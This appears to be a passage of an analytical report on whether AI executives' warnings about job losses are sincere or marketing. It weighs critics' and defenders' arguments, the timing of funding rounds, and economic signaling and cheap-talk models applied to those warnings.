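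Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. If every developer has to pay for the same licence or safety tests, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up may go under. Amodei's proposals on jobs would not put start-ups at this disadvantage. A 3 percent token tax rises and falls with revenue, and wage insurance or better employment statistics would hurt a start-up no more than Anthropic. The capture motive fits his warnings about dangerous models better, because there he asks for rules on developers. His warnings about jobs might still lead legislators to consult him on every question about AI, but that is an indirect way to get a favourable rule. Lobbying records are better evidence of capture than speeches.

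One proposal in Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) is hard to explain as salesmanship. The company urges employers to retrain people before cutting staff, and offers its business customers training to help, which is also a way of selling to them. But it adds that retraining may fail if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, and that policymakers would then "need to carefully consider the pace of AI rollout". A seller has no obvious reason to suggest that governments might slow down its sales. However, the suggestion applies only to a future that may not come, so Anthropic gives up little by making it now.

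A leader who wants to escape blame later will warn early, before a large audience, and will say that governments must act. Amodei has done all of this, but he would have done the same if he only wanted to inform people. The two motives differ mainly in how precise they would make his warnings. A leader avoiding blame needs only a vague warning, which nobody can prove wrong, and may be embarrassed later if he gives a number and a date. Amodei gave both, although he said "could", which lets him deny that he made a firm prediction.

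Warnings can also help a company hire. Several of Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and researchers with similar concerns may prefer a company that talks about them. But this motive explains warnings about losing control of AI much better than warnings about office jobs, because a prediction that AI will replace young software engineers gives them little reason to join the company making it.

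Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is the best-known proponent of the distraction motive. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises her comments to the BBC that the companies' talk of danger to humanity is part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. *AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, presents the idea as a decision problem. Policymakers can write rules either for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental work, or for today's narrower systems, and AGI may or may not arrive. If it arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear either way, according to the post. If it does not, rules for today's systems restrict the companies,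 while rules for AGI leave them free to profit, so the companies do better if lawmakers worry about AGI.

That argument depends on setting aside the cases with unclear effects, and some rules for AGI, such as a ban on training larger models, would hurt the companies whether or not AGI arrives. It also fits warnings about job loss badly, because the author lists economic exclusion among the down-to-earth problems that talk of AGI crowds out, and a warning about mass unemployment draws attention to that problem. A company could still use future unemployment to distract from how it treats workers today, but that subject is very close to the one it would be hiding.

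### The marketing argument, claim by claim

The full marketing argument consists of four claims: that a warning describes the product as powerful, that someone who hears it gives the company money or influence, that the company's leaders warn for that reason, and that listeners should therefore disregard the forecast. Few critics hold all four, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

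The claim about power is the most secure. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, joked in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a technology capable of ending civilization could presumably answer a few emails for you. It takes a leap of imagination to hear a warning about extinction as a sales pitch, because no customer wants to buy the ability to wipe out civilization, but a warning about job loss is directly about the office work employers buy the product to do.

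Critics disagree about who rewards companies for these warnings. LeCun thinks it is customers. Bender thinks it is investors, and has said that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, pointed to regulators in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competitors. A forecast that excites an investor may frighten a legislator into taxing the company,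 so a leader who warns in public cannot count on all these audiences to reward the warning.

Jensen Huang has gone furthest in claiming to know why the leaders warn. When a reporter in Paris asked him about Amodei's forecast in June 2025, he said Amodei believes AI is so scary and so expensive that nobody else should build it, and so powerful that it will put everybody out of work. Huang said this "explains why they should be the only company building it". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too (Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

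By September 2026 Huang was making a different accusation, about predictions that AI will end the world. He told CBS that such claims make no sense coming from the people building the technology, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that they really want relief from existing laws. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, also quotes him admitting, "I don't know what their motives are." The two accusations call for different evidence, because a company that wants to be the only builder would ask for strict licensing, while one that wants relief from the law would ask for immunity.

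Huang reasons by elimination, and his conclusion follows only if nobody could sincerely fear a technology and still build it. But people can do both if they think others will build it anyway and do it worse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Because he had left the company, he had less reason than Amodei to advertise its products.

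Serazio's version avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on the leaders' motives. He argues that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and can be both alarm and advertising. That makes his argument harder to refute, but it also means that a warning's benefit to the company is no longer a reason to think the leader is insincere. A warning that is both sincere and profitable may well be accurate.

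LeCun's better reason for disregarding the forecasts concerns expertise rather than motive. In April he said that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, and told people not to listen on this topic to Altman, to the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, or to himself (Business Today (2026)). In May he called the idea that AI will erase 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid" and said that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains (Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026)), but his advice not to listen to him applies to these claims too.

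The critics have interests as well. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, a company betting that today's models cannot reason well enough and a different kind of AI is needed. His pitch would be weaker if today's models could already replace half of junior office staff. Huang sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, so a slowdown would cost him sales. If only a few companies could build advanced models, he would also have fewer customers, with more power to negotiate prices. At the Paris event where he criticised Amodei for wanting to keep AI to a few, he also announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral and more than 20 planned data centres across Europe. His tone has also hardened. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that he gave a zero percent chance that AI ends the world by 2030 a few weeks after saying that developers should pace themselves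 if they felt out of control. None of this makes Huang or LeCun wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei for having a stake should discount them too.

### The defenders' replies, applied to jobs

Defenders of the sincere reading mostly argue about extinction, and their replies do not carry over unchanged to employment.

Their most common reply is that people worried about AI long before there were companies to profit from it, which is clearly true of the fear of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI would be foolish, and that before Amodei joined the company, they advised him against making AI systems ever larger. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the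 greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

The history of the job warnings is thinner. In January 2016, soon after OpenAI's founding and years before it had anything to sell, Altman announced that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, would fund research into basic income, because he expected technology to go on eliminating traditional jobs. He therefore held this belief before it could help him sell ChatGPT. But most people who think about automation believe something similar, and the belief doesn't specify how many jobs will go or when. By 2023, when he told *The Atlantic* that "jobs are definitely going to go away", a remark that the Daily Caller News Foundation recalls, OpenAI was selling a product that might eliminate jobs. The forecast of losing half of entry-level office jobs within five years dates from 2025. The early history is much stronger evidence that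 the leaders sincerely expect job losses than that they sincerely expect them to happen so fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that when Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he left out the threat to humanity's existence and listed privacy, disinformation and economic impacts among his concerns. Job loss was one of the milder risks to raise at that hearing, so a leader who wanted to seem responsible without alarming anyone could have chosen it.

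Another reply is that if frightening people sold AI, every company would do it, yet Meta, for example, does not. This argument works fairly well for warnings about extinction, because Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft stand to gain as much as anyone from seeming powerful, and their chief executives have mostly played that danger down. It works badly for warnings about jobs, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and gains little from telling employers that software can replace their staff. Zuckerberg now says that there should in theory be more jobs in future, provided that companies make people productive faster than they automate, according to 凤凰网, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026. He said this around the time Meta was laying off about 8,000 people. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so the difference between the two companies is roughly what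 the sales motive predicts.

Other companies fit it less well. Google and Amazon also sell AI to businesses, but neither has made a forecast comparable to Amodei's. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's workforce over the following years, but by February 2026 he was talking about AI's potential to create jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, yet by mid-2026 their leaders were saying nearly opposite things.

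Disagreements within a single company are more revealing. Suleyman and Nadella have the same customers and shareholders, as do Dario and Daniela Amodei, so a company's motives cannot easily explain why one of each pair sounds alarmed and the other does not. The difference could come from belief or temperament, or from a division of labour in which the chief executive warns the public and the president reassures the customers. These explanations would look much the same from outside the company.

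Defenders also say that motives do not settle facts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that knowing whether talk of danger is profitable helps a little in judging how far to trust the speakers and not much in judging the danger. They are right, but motives matter more when a listener depends on the speaker for information. Someone who wonders what an unreleased model can do has few sources besides the company that built it, so the company's motives matter a good deal. Economists can study the effect on jobs through payroll records and household surveys, without relying on Amodei. Of the three replies, this one is therefore stronger for jobs than for extinction, though the data could count against the forecast as easily as for it.

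Defenders of the extinction warnings can also point to people with no stake who share the fear, including Hinton and some whistleblowers. On job loss, the obvious disinterested experts are labour economists, and most of them have been more doubtful than Amodei.

### Warnings and money, by date

If leaders warned to impress investors, the warnings should come shortly before the company raises money. Amodei has the longest record of dated warnings, so he is the easiest leader to test. The investment dates below are when the companies announced the deals.

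| Amodei's message | What happened to Anthropic's funding |
|---|---|
| October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's benefits | six weeks later, Amazon invested a further $4 billion |
| 28 May 2025: the first warning, in Axios | 14 weeks later, a $13 billion funding round |
| 16 November 2025: the figures again, on *60 Minutes* | two days later, Microsoft and Nvidia pledged up to $15 billion |
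| 26 January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* | 17 days later, a $30 billion round |
| 5 May 2026: the gentler message to financial firms | by early July, a confidential filing to sell shares to the public |
| June 2026: the original figures, on ABC News | by early July, the same confidential filing |
| late November 2026: a renewed warning | a month earlier, the public version of the filing |

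A funding announcement followed nearly every warning, but funding announcements also followed everything else, including the optimistic 2024 essay. Every day between 4 June 2025 and 12 February 2026 fell within the 90 days before one of these announcements, so Amodei would have seemed to be preparing for a deal whenever he spoke in those eight months. The timing of his warnings is therefore not evidence against him.

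Investors putting in billions also see a company's accounts and forecasts in private, so they do not need to rely on Axios for them. But small investors hear about the company mostly through the news, and they matter when it sells shares to the public. The timing slightly favours Amodei. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s report on its share structure, and he warned about jobs again a month later. Companies in that position usually say little, because American law limits how they may promote a share sale, and few advisers would recommend talking about mass unemployment.

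Suleyman's forecast in February 2026 had the shortest deadline of all, though Microsoft had no funding round to prepare for. He may still have wanted to sell software, but his example suggests that leaders make extreme forecasts even when they don't need investors' money.

A deeper problem with inferring motives from dates is that a new and better model gives a sincere leader a reason to be alarmed and investors a reason to pay. Anthropic released a new generation of Claude less than a week before the Axios interview. Sincerity and marketing both predict a warning at about that time, so the date cannot distinguish them. Showing that the money came first would require private records of when the talks with investors began, who proposed the interview, and what Amodei was telling colleagues before either happened.

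### Why the tone softened in 2026

Altman, Suleyman, Zuckerberg and Jassy sounded more cheerful about jobs by mid-2026 than they had a year earlier, and Amodei briefly did too. Commentators have offered several explanations, and comparing who changed their tone with who did not helps to judge between them.

The most popular explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares. 华尔街见闻 reported in July that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion and planned to raise at least $60 billion. It quoted Bob Hutchins, an adviser on AI strategy, as saying that no company can win over bankers and small investors with talk of social collapse. He said that in 2025 chief executives were talking to technology reporters who liked bold statements, but a year later they were talking to bankers and a public that had had enough. This explanation fits Altman, but not Suleyman, Zuckerberg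 or Jassy, whose companies have been on the stock market for years. It also doesn't fit Amodei, who returned to his original figures in June even though Anthropic was about to sell shares too.

Public hostility explains more of the cases, because it affects every company that wants customers and permission to build data centres. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026), an Italian article from June, argues that chief executives had realised that apocalyptic forecasts no longer helped business. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told the *Wall Street Journal* that saying your great new product will destroy the economy is simply bad business. If he is right, the earlier warnings would have been bad business in 2025 too, which makes them harder to explain as marketing. The usual answer is that leaders misjudged how the public would react, or were addressing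 a different audience. Either may be true, but anyone who gives this answer can no longer claim that the warnings were obviously good advertising.

Autor suggested another explanation in the same remarks: the leaders may have noticed that the labour market had not collapsed. Evidence from outside the AI industry gives this some support. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large layoffs fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. Most of them buy AI rather than sell it, so they were not preparing the market for OpenAI's shares, but their expectations moved in the same direction as Altman's. Their expectations may have changed because of what they saw in their own firms, or because of what they heard from Altman and the rest of the news.

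Leaders also cite research by the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs, which found that employment at the firms spending most on AI grew about 10 percent faster than at similar firms that had not adopted it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a fast-growing firm has more money to spend on AI and more need to hire, regardless of AI's effect on jobs.

Altman's own explanation is that he changed his mind. This is consistent with the labour data, and he conceded more than he needed to when he called OpenAI's social and economic predictions "pretty wrong". But his new message also helps sell AI. Commonwealth Bank's *'We try to think out loud'* (2026) records him saying at the same event in Sydney that businesses which failed to take AI coding tools seriously would not be competitive. He later told CNBC that the keenest adopters of AI he knew were also the companies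 hiring the most. An employer who heard both remarks would conclude that buying AI is necessary and painless. Anyone who dismissed the warnings because they helped OpenAI should be equally wary of the reassurance.

These explanations predict different behaviour over the next few years. If the softer tone came from the labour data, leaders should start warning again soon after entry-level employment falls sharply, even if the public hates to hear it. If it came from the share sales, the warnings should return once the shares are sold, regardless of the labour data. If it came from public hostility, the warnings should not return until the polls improve.

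## Working out whether a warning costs the speaker anything

A worried leader and a calculating one can give the same warning at the same time, so timing and tone can only partly distinguish them. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what a listener can learn from someone who has a reason to mislead. Their models are simple enough to check by hand, and the same arithmetic applies to an AI company's warnings.

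### How a diploma can carry information

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell how good applicants are until some time after hiring them. Suppose half of them produce work worth 1 to the employer and half produce work worth 2. Every applicant will claim to be in the better half, so the employer ignores the claim and pays everyone the average, 1.5.

Applicants can also get an education, which Spence measures in units. He assumes it teaches them nothing useful for the job. Each unit costs a weak applicant 1 and a strong applicant 0.5, counting time and effort as well as fees. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is strong, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. A weak applicant would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so he gets no education. A strong applicant has to spend only 0.75, so she gets 1.5 units. The educated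 recruits then turn out to be strong, so the employer has no reason to change his mind. Economists say that the two groups *separate*.

The employer could have set the required level of education, y, anywhere between 1 and 2 units. Weak applicants stay away when y is more than the extra pay of 1, and strong applicants come forward when y/2 is less than 1. At a bar of 0.8, both groups would get the education, or *pool*, so the employer could not use it to tell them apart, and half of the educated recruits would disappoint him. At a bar of 2.5, even the strong applicants would stay away.

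So the education is informative only because it costs weak applicants more. Raising the bar from 1.1 to 1.9 units nearly doubles what strong applicants spend and gives the employer no extra information. Everyone can also end up paying for education that gives the employer no information. Suppose a unit costs both groups 1, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units and 1 to anyone without. Every applicant will buy the 0.4 units to avoid the lower wage. An outsider who saw them all paying might well conclude, wrongly, that the education was evidence of ability.

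### The same test for a company

Two AI companies could be in the same position as the applicants. One believes its technology will destroy half of all entry-level office jobs. The other doesn't, but has noticed that saying so attracts attention. Listeners can tell from a warning which company they are dealing with only if the warning is worth giving for the first company and not for the second.

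Most of the costs that make the warnings look brave fail this test, because they would be the same whether or not the speaker believed what he said. An alarmed town may refuse permission for a data centre, a legislator may propose a tax, and a customer's staff may resist using the software. All of this would hurt the company, but these people are reacting to its leader's words and can't see his beliefs.

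A warning that would cost a sincere and an insincere company leader the same amount can still be informative if they get different things out of it. The insincere leader warns only if the commercial gain, including sales, investment and influence, exceeds the commercial loss. The sincere leader also values people being better prepared, and will accept some net loss for that. If a warning brings in $2 billion and loses $1 billion, both leaders give it, so listeners learn nothing. If it brings in $1 billion and loses $2 billion, the insincere leader keeps quiet, so anyone who does warn probably cares about something besides money. A warning is therefore a statement against interest only if the speaker expected to lose money on balance, and its critics and defenders disagree about whether the speaker did.

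A company could also choose an act whose cost depends on whether its forecast comes true, but the most natural choice, a promise to pay if the forecast is right, is poor evidence that the company believes it. Suppose it promises $1 billion to displaced workers if US unemployment reaches 10 percent by May 2030. A leader who thinks the chance is one in two expects to pay $500 million, while one who privately thinks it is one in twenty expects to pay $50 million. The expected cost is therefore a tenth as much for the company that doubts its own forecast. The promise may be good evidence of generosity, since a company that expected to pay and cared nothing for the workers would not make it.

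A company would show that it believes its warning by making an odd promise, to pay $1 billion if unemployment does *not* reach 10 percent. The believer again expects to pay $500 million, but the doubter now expects to pay $950 million. If being believed is worth $700 million to each company, only the believer will make the promise. David Manheim took this side of his bet on unemployment in 2027, but for $1,000, which is too little to matter to the head of an AI company.

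This promise is also flawed, because if governments took the warning seriously and kept people in work, a sincere company would have to pay even though its warning had worked. A fairer promise would depend on something that policy affects less, such as whether software can complete a fixed list of junior analysts' tasks without help by a given date. That would test only what the company predicted about the technology.

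Spence adds that a signal can separate strong applicants from weak ones only if it is available at a cost that deters the weak but not the strong. If applicants could buy education only in lumps of one unit or three, the groups could never separate, because one unit would not deter the weak and three would cost the strong more than they gained. AI leaders may face a similar gap. An interview costs almost nothing and halting all sales would ruin the company, so continuing to sell while giving warnings does not show that a leader is insincere. Wagers and binding pledges are useful because they cost more than an interview but less than a halt.

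### A speaker who exaggerates a little

Talk that costs the speaker nothing can still be informative, as long as the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much the listener can learn as their wishes diverge. *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the simplest version. The speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The listener has to choose a number as close as possible to the true one, but the speaker wants that choice to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the choice and what they wanted. In lecture slides from Duke University (2025), the speaker is a manager who wants shareholders to invest more than the firm's prospects justify.

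For a job-loss warning, let the number be the rise in unemployment that AI will cause by 2030, where 0 means no rise and 1 means a rise of 20 percentage points. The listener is a government deciding how large a rise to prepare for. A bias of 0.1 means that the leader wants the government to prepare for a rise 2 points larger than he expects. He might want this to make his product look powerful, or because he thinks governments always do too little. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so even a sincere leader can have a bias. Amodei's wish "to jolt people awake" suggests that he may have one.

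A leader with any bias can't convey an exact figure. If officials took his numbers at face value, he would say 10 points when he expected 8. They would learn to subtract 2, he would start saying 12, and this would go on until his numbers meant nothing. But he can still convey something vaguer. Suppose he says only "small" or "large", and t is the dividing line between them. On hearing "small", the government prepares for the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "large", it prepares for the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. The line holds only if a leader who expects exactly t has no preference between the two words. What he wants is t + b, where b is the bias, so that figure has to lie halfway between the government's two responses:

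t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "small" and "large" falls at 0.3, or a 6-point rise in unemployment. If a leader says "small", the government expects a rise of less than 6 points and prepares for 3. If he says "large", it expects a rise of 6 to 20 points and prepares for 13. A leader who expects a 6-point rise would like the government to prepare for 8, which is 5 points from either response. One who expects 5 would like it to prepare for 7, which is closer to 3 than to 13, so he truthfully says "small".

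At that bias, the leader can credibly send at most two different messages. A third would require a bias below 1/12, or about 1.7 points of unemployment. As the bias grows, the cutoff for saying "large" falls, and it reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, or 5 points. The leader then says "large" whatever he knows, so the government learns nothing from him.

A leader who exaggerates somewhat is therefore still worth hearing. With a bias of 0.1, hearing only "small" or "large" from him reduces the government's expected squared error by 63 percent. But listeners can't take his exact figures literally, because in this model forecasts of 10 and 20 percent unemployment both mean "large".

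The alarming word covers a range of 14 points and the reassuring one only 6, so reassurance from a person with a reason to alarm is more precise than alarm. Altman's statement in Sydney would deserve this extra weight if he still gained from exaggerating. If the coming share sale had instead given him a reason to play down the disruption by the same amount, the line between the two words would sit at 14 points, and reassurance would be the vaguer message.

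Sobel and Crawford assume that listeners know the speaker's bias. The public doesn't know Amodei's, and much of the disagreement between the sincere and marketing readings is about how large it is. On the sincere reading, it is near zero, while LeCun's remark about a "vested interest" implies that it is large. The model also allows for a moderate bias, in which case the warnings are informative but imprecise. Few people in the debate take this position.

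The leader's bias hurts him too. Wolitzky shows that in this version of the model both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the government learns more, because a badly informed government prepares too little when the danger is great. Even a self-interested leader might therefore want a way to commit himself to telling the truth.

Reading a warning purely as marketing assumes more than bias. It assumes the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. When a speaker always wants a yes and the listener has only one decision to make, talk alone carries no information. Wolitzky gives an exception in which a seller offers two goods to a buyer. A buyer who knows nothing about the goods will buy with a probability of one half. If the seller says which is better, the buyer believes it, because the seller can make a sale with either good, and the probability of buying rises to two thirds.

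Listeners can take an AI company leader more seriously about which jobs AI will affect first than about how many it will affect in total. A company that wants to seem powerful gains as much from saying that accountants will lose work before nurses as from saying the reverse. This doesn't hold if the company earns more from one group than from the other, as Microsoft does from office workers.

Statements are harder to fake when lying is costly. The introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions in this field, one in which speakers can say anything and one in which they can hide evidence but can't lie about it. Between them are cases where speakers can lie, but at a cost. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives the speaker both free talk and a second channel on which misreporting is costly. For an AI leader, interviews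 resemble the first channel and legal filings the second, and a listener can check one against the other.

### Employers and regulators in the same audience

A leader who warns on television speaks to employers, investors, workers and regulators at once. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied how a second audience changes what the first can believe. In one of their examples, a firm talks to a credit-rating agency and a trade union. The firm always wants the agency to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor, so neither would believe what it said in private. In public, a lie that helped it with one audience would hurt it with the other, so the firm may do best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

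Suppose an AI company knows whether large job losses are coming. If it warns of them, employers buy its software and investors put in money. That is worth 5 to the company if the losses are coming, but only 3 if they are not, because customers will cancel when they find that the software can't replace anyone. A warning also alarms workers and regulators, which costs the company the same amount in both cases. The table shows how the company's behaviour depends on that cost.

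| Cost of alarming workers and regulators | Net result of warning if losses are coming | Net result if they are not | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +2 | warns in both cases |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | warns only if it is true |
| 7 | −2 | −4 | never warns |

Listeners learn something only in the middle row. If the public hardly reacts, the warning is an advertisement, and if it reacts fiercely, the company keeps quiet even about a danger it knows to be real. In separate private meetings, the company would warn employers whether or not the danger was real and would never warn regulators, so neither group would learn anything.

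The middle row exists only because a false warning brings in less than a true one. If customers took years to find out that the software had disappointed them, a false warning might also be worth 5, and no public reaction, however large, would make the company warn only when the warning was true. Hostile regulators are therefore not enough to make a warning credible. Something also has to make exaggeration less profitable than accurate warning, such as customers who test the software before they pay for much of it. Businesses often try AI products first, but a small investor who buys shares after reading the forecast can't.

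The split into friendly and hostile audiences is also too simple. Some regulators may reward the speaker with a say in policy, as critics who suspect regulatory capture believe, and some employers may avoid a company whose leader frightens their staff. If regulators bring the company more influence than trouble, the cost listed for them in the table is negative, and the company warns in both cases.

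A second audience can also destroy trust that would exist in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. Someone writing a reference may be less candid if the candidate will read it. Similarly, an AI company might tell a labour ministry in confidence which customers had cut staff after buying its software, but not say so in public, where those customers would hear. For such details, a confidential report could be more reliable than a speech, and a leader's public silence is weak evidence of what he knows.

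Sometimes a speaker does best by being vague with everyone. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has one promotion to give and two candidates who will each stay as long as they have a fair chance of getting it. If the boss names the winner, the other leaves, so the boss says nothing. An AI company is in a similar position if employers are already buying its products and legislators are already leaving it alone. A clear forecast of disaster might prompt the legislators to act, and a clear denial might put off the buyers. So even a well-informed leader has a reason to say that AI "could" eliminate half of a group of jobs without ever saying how likely that is.

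### Four ways of paying

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, a political science paper on threats between states, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can *sink costs* by spending money at once, for instance on mobilising troops, or *tie its hands* by making a public commitment that its own citizens will punish it for breaking. In the equilibria of his model, leaders never bluff with either signal.

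Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two types differ both in when the speaker bears the cost and in whether it depends on following through. A sunk cost is one the speaker has already borne and can't recover, whereas a tied-hands cost comes later, and only if the speaker fails to act. Combining these features differently gives two more types. *Installment costs* are future costs that the speaker bears whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* are ones the speaker bears now but can offset later by following through. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out, since packing is already part of the work of leaving.

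*Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four types to AI. Its examples include public promises to test models, spending on test facilities, long-running checks on the chips in data centres, and investment in models whose workings people can understand. None of these concerns employment, but equivalents are easy to think of. The last column of the table applies Spence's test to each one.

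| Type of cost | When the company pays | Example for a job-loss warning | Does it cost more if the company doubts its forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | now, with no refund | it gives $500 million to retraining colleges | no, the cost is the same |
| Tied hands | later, if it breaks its word | it vows to support displaced workers if unemployment reaches 10 percent | no, the cost is lower, as it doesn't expect to have to keep the vow |
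| Installment | in fixed sums over several years | it funds a yearly survey of its customers' staffing until 2030 | no, unless it plans to stop paying |
| Reducible | now, with a possible refund later | it stops hiring junior staff and relies on its own software | yes, as it recovers the cost only if the software can do the work |

Three of the four types would show little about whether the leader believes the forecast, because the types come from the study of threats and promises. A government that threatens war is stating what it intends to do, and its rival wants to know whether it will follow through. Amodei's warning is mainly a claim about what will happen to other people's jobs. He has nothing to follow through on, so he would lose little by backing down unless he attaches a promise to the forecast. Even then, the promise would mostly be evidence of whether the company will help displaced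 workers, rather than whether he expects there to be many of them.

The reducible cost comes closest to testing whether the speaker believes the warning. In Quek's version, the speaker gets the money back by carrying out the threat. The nearest equivalent for a forecast is a cost that the speaker gets back if the forecast is right. A company that stopped hiring juniors because it trusted its own software would suffer if the software fell short. But this would show only that the software could do junior work at an AI company, where the staff know how to use it and write a lot of code. It would also be good advertising, so a company that doubted its software might accept some of the loss for the publicity.

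Small sacrifices may do nothing for a speaker's credibility. Quek ran experiments in which 1,707 American adults read about one country threatening another with war over territory. The signal had cost the first country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of ten, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. With reducible costs, the rating rose at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. One explanation, which Fearon had suggested, is that a speaker who chooses a small cost when a large one is available reveals how little he is willing to sacrifice. If people judge companies as the participants judged these countries, a modest grant to a retraining charity would not make a company's warning of mass unemployment more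 credible.

Patell and Guest (2026) identify two further weaknesses in promises about a world transformed by AI. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The gains from breaking such a promise later may be so large that no penalty arranged today would matter, and the people who made the promise may have changed their minds or left office.

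A company that promises to share its wealth if AI replaces office workers might later break that promise. The promise would come due when the company was richest and governments most depended on it, so a fine that looks crippling in 2026 might be trivial by then. After a share sale, the company would also have to answer to new investors who had promised nothing. A contract that hands over shares now would be more credible than a pledge to hand over profits later, because the company could not take the shares back.

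Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of good intent work as signals only if they reliably go together with good conduct, and that anything a developer visibly does is a candidate signal, intended or not. Listeners should therefore also consider acts that a company doesn't publicise. A misleading signal doesn't prove that the sender meant to mislead. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. For example, a legislator may see a chief executive's support for a tax as a great concession when the company regards the tax as a minor expense that its competitors will also have to pay.

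### Rivals who suspect exaggeration

Other developers hear the warnings too, and they know enough to judge them but have a reason to doubt them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory that pauses because of a false alarm falls behind, so each suspects the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. Both wait for stronger evidence than they should, and even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. A laboratory that discloses only its most alarming results also makes its rival less willing to trust what it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence.

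The model concerns catastrophic risks, but much of it carries over to jobs. If Anthropic persuaded OpenAI that mass unemployment was coming and OpenAI sold less aggressively as a result, Anthropic could gain customers. OpenAI therefore has reason to be suspicious even if the warning is sincere. But warnings about jobs should be easier to verify than warnings about most other dangers. Each large developer has records of how its customers use its models, and could check whether they are handing over whole tasks or asking for help. If a competitor with the same kind of records publicly agreed with Amodei's forecast, that would be stronger evidence than another interview with Amodei. Altman's disagreement is informative for the same reason, but less so, because he too has a product to sell and an interest in contradicting a rival.

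Publishing the evidence would make a warning more credible, but it can also weaken the speaker's competitive position. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from an episode in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, a laboratory has solid proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets others protect themselves, but a competitor may also infer that the laboratory is ahead, because dangerous results turn up more often in advanced projects, and speed up in response. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often than one that is behind.

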